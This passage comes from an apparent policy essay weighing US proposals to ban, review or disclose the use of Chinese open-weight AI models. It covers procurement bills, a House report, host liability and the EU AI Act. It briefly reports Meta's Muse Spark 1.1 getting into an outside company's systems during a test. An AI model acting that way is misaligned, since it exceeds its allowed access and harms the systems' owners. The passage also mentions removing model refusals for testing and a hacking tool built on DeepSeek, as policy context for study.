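Procurement bans are the most developed proposals. On 1 October, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced the China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670). According to Zhou, the bill would forbid federal agencies to use or buy models from "foreign entities of concern", make them remove such models from existing systems, and bar them from buying software built on such models. It has limited exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before a new Congress meets in January.

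Section 1651 of the Senate's annual defence bill covers only the Defense Department but defines the forbidden models more broadly. It names ten companies, including Z.AI, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, and extends to "derivative" models made by fine-tuning, distilling, merging or compressing one of theirs. The copy of GLM-5.2 that Hugging Face used would count as a derivative because Nvidia had compressed it.

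An agency has good reason to keep a model it doesn't trust out of its own systems, and a ban can do that. The government has sometimes been careless about which models it uses. AsiaOne reports that a federal website used an Alibaba model to search proposed regulations, even though the FBI had accused Alibaba of copying Anthropic's technology.

The restriction would burden the agencies' security teams and the companies that supply them. A firm that investigates break-ins for both private and federal clients might drop Chinese models altogether, because keeping two sets of tools is expensive. The exception for security research might not cover an emergency investigation, so Congress could reduce the harm by explicitly including incident response in the exception.

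### What the House investigation recommends

On 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published a joint report that goes further. It makes 12 recommendations, including a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and in sensitive functions of critical infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). Under such a ban, a power company or hospital might be unable to use a Chinese model to examine an attack, even if it had no other way to do so.

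The committees' chairmen compare Chinese models to the cheap telecoms equipment that Huawei and ZTE sold to American carriers. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The comparison fits better for companies that have built products on a Chinese model than for security teams, which can switch models more easily.

The chairmen also write that someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October, using a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. This case would be stronger evidence of the danger of open releases than most earlier ones if the attacker ran the model's weights privately, but withholding the weights would have made no difference if the attacker used DeepSeek's hosted service.

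Keeping Chinese models out of American companies would not have protected the Korean banks. The chairmen warn that attackers abroad can use the models for hacking, while a ban on contractors using them addresses dependence on the models and their untrustworthy behaviour. The chairmen's recommendations to share threat information and strengthen defences are better suited to the danger of hacking.

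### Rules for American hosts

Officials have also considered acting against the companies that make Chinese models available. According to ChinaTechNews, one proposal was an executive order requiring American hosts to guarantee the models' security and accept liability if someone compromised them. Commerce officials also circulated draft rules that would have used powers over technology supply chains, but the drafts failed after colleagues objected that they would harm innovation. Some of those colleagues have since left, and officials who favour tougher measures have gained influence.

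Liability rules could come closer to a ban than any other measure on the list. If liability made hosting too risky, Hugging Face might remove the weights and American cloud companies might refuse to run them. That would inconvenience casual attackers but not a capable foreign group, which could download the weights elsewhere.

Defenders without suitable hardware would lose their safest way to use a Chinese model, renting it from an approved American company. In June, CNAS (2026), the think tank that published Remler's *Red Lines*, proposed that Commerce set out good practice for cloud companies that test and monitor models from untrusted developers. This milder measure would preserve access and might make it safer.

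### Official warnings

ChinaTechNews reports that the NSA and the White House's national cyber director considered warning businesses about Chinese models. CNAS proposed that Commerce publish a security assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release, and that CISA issue alerts. Congress was also considering a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

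The government already warns users through CAISI, which has published reports on Chinese models since 2025. September's joint advisory instead addressed the copying of American models.

A warning is easy to issue and can help defenders if it describes a particular model accurately, though it can't stop anyone from downloading the model. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 20 days after the weights came out, and an earlier one might have helped companies prepare. But 72 hours is short for a careful test. AISI needed repeated runs on each simulated network, and hurried testing could miss the most important abilities. Blanket warnings about Chinese models would be less useful, since the models differ so much in how easily an attacker can hijack them.

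### The disclosure proposal

The newest idea is to make American companies such as Airbnb disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Reuters reported on 20 November, in an article carried by AsiaOne, that the Treasury and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had discussed it. It wasn't clear whether the idea was gaining support or would become a formal rule.

Officials hoped publicity would discourage companies without the need for restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. Moolenaar welcomed the discussions and called disclosure "an important step" in managing the risks.

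Customers may reasonably want to know which model handles their data. But if the disclosure rule also covers internal tools, a company that used GLM-5.3 to study a break-in might have to say so publicly. Attackers would then know which model to practise on. The House committees recommend an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. A company could give this list to its customers and regulators without publishing it, which would serve most of the same purpose.

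### The campaign against a ban

Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter warning against broad restrictions on open models, according to Lawfare. Nvidia has a commercial reason to sign, since demand for its chips grows when more people run their own models. David Sacks, by then an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". Sources told Axios big AI companies or their allies had proposed restrictions on open models every few months.

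Both camps therefore have money at stake, but that doesn't settle who is right about security. Stout makes the campaign's strongest security argument, that expensive subscriptions can't protect billions of devices. He thinks local open models may be the only affordable way to look for phishing and review logs on that scale. Those jobs don't require the best hacking model, though, so a government could leave small and medium-sized open models alone and still worry about a model that writes exploits.

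### Reviewing open models without banning them

MacCarthy opposes a ban on open models but thinks the campaign won too much. The administration's voluntary safety review, which grew out of an executive order in June, apparently excludes open-weight models. He argues that developers that publish weights shouldn't be excused from testing. Meta disclosed on 5 August that its closed model Muse Spark 1.1 had got into an outside company's systems during a test. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy sees no reason to test that version less.

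*Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) applies the same reasoning to Chinese developers and calls for mandatory safety testing of every model, whatever its origin.

A common objection is that users can remove a tested model's safeguards. Testers can address this by removing the refusals themselves and testing what the model can then do, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. MacCarthy instead replies that users can also remove safeguards from closed models, for example through fine-tuning. That reply is weak, because the developer of a closed model can monitor its fine-tuning customers and cut them off.

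Dealing with a model that fails review is harder. MacCarthy accepts that reviews must be backed by the threat of a ban. The government could stop an American developer from publishing a model before anyone had a copy, but it could only shut a Chinese developer out of the American market, and attackers elsewhere would still get the weights. MacCarthy hopes Beijing would cooperate to keep access to that market. That was at least possible in August, when Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thought Beijing had not decided how to balance openness against control, but China's draft export controls have since treated open releases leniently.

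In a tougher commentary, also published in August, CNAS argues that the lasting answer is to "go on offense against China's AI developers", because the threat will grow as their models improve and more businesses adopt them.

The European Union already reviews the most capable open models without banning them. Its AI Act exempts open-weight developers from some paperwork unless a model poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training used more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must then assess the risks, test the model by attacking it, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. The duties apply to any company, including a Chinese one, that offers such a model in the EU. Regulators can order a company to withdraw a model, but not to recall the copies that users already have.

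### Do open weights discourage investment?

Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who now heads strategic futures at OpenAI, makes an economic case against open weights. In Stout's summary, Ball calls them "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage companies from investing in better models. He expects a world dominated by open weights to end in "full AI communism", with the state supplying AI as public infrastructure.

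Stout answers with the example of Linux, a free operating system that copied many functions of Windows and became the basis of Android and much of cloud computing. Companies earned money from other products. He adds that free models threaten closed ones only if customers decide the best models aren't worth the price. In his view, Ball can't claim both that the best models are very valuable and that open weights will destroy the incentive to build them.

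Ball could claim both, because a new model may be worth a great deal to its users and still lose money if a free one nearly as good appears four months later, before the developer has recovered its costs. Patents exist to solve this kind of problem. If investment fell, defenders would suffer too, because their head start comes from closed models being ahead of open ones. There is little sign of this so far, since AISI found closed models' hacking abilities improving faster in early 2026 than in late 2025.

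Even if Ball is right about investment, a ban in one country might not help much, since free Chinese models would still compete with American ones everywhere else. Stout treats Ball's stronger complaint, that China is exporting aggressively, as a matter for trade law. He doubts a trade case would succeed, because a company that gives its models away has no obvious way to raise prices later.

### Would limits on American open models spread Chinese ones?

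Some proposals would restrict American developers' open releases as well. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* argues that this would lead the rest of the world to use Chinese models without slowing China. Governments, universities and start-ups that can't afford closed models will build on open ones. Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year, and developers have made more than 200,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen family.

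Graylin and Rosenwasser report similar findings. On OpenRouter, Chinese open-weight models accounted for less than 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 and about 61 per cent of use among the top models in 2026. Singapore's national model now builds on Qwen.

These figures show that Chinese models are popular, but the models became popular while American companies could publish theirs freely. Price and quality probably explain more of the change than American policy does. Still, the prediction is plausible, because someone who wants an open model and can't get a good American one has few alternatives to Chinese models.

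The effect on security depends on how capable the restricted models are. In late 2026, the best American open models were behind the best Chinese ones. Blocking the American models would have barely hindered attackers, who could still have used the Chinese ones, but defenders who wanted to avoid Chinese models for political or supply reasons would have lost Beam and Nemotron. Such a restriction harms security unless defenders have vetted access to the restricted models.

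If an American company wanted to publish a model well ahead of anything from China, delaying the release could give defenders months to prepare, because attackers would have no equivalent to download. A rule based on marginal risk would distinguish such a model from one that already has Chinese equivalents, while a ban on all American open releases would block both.
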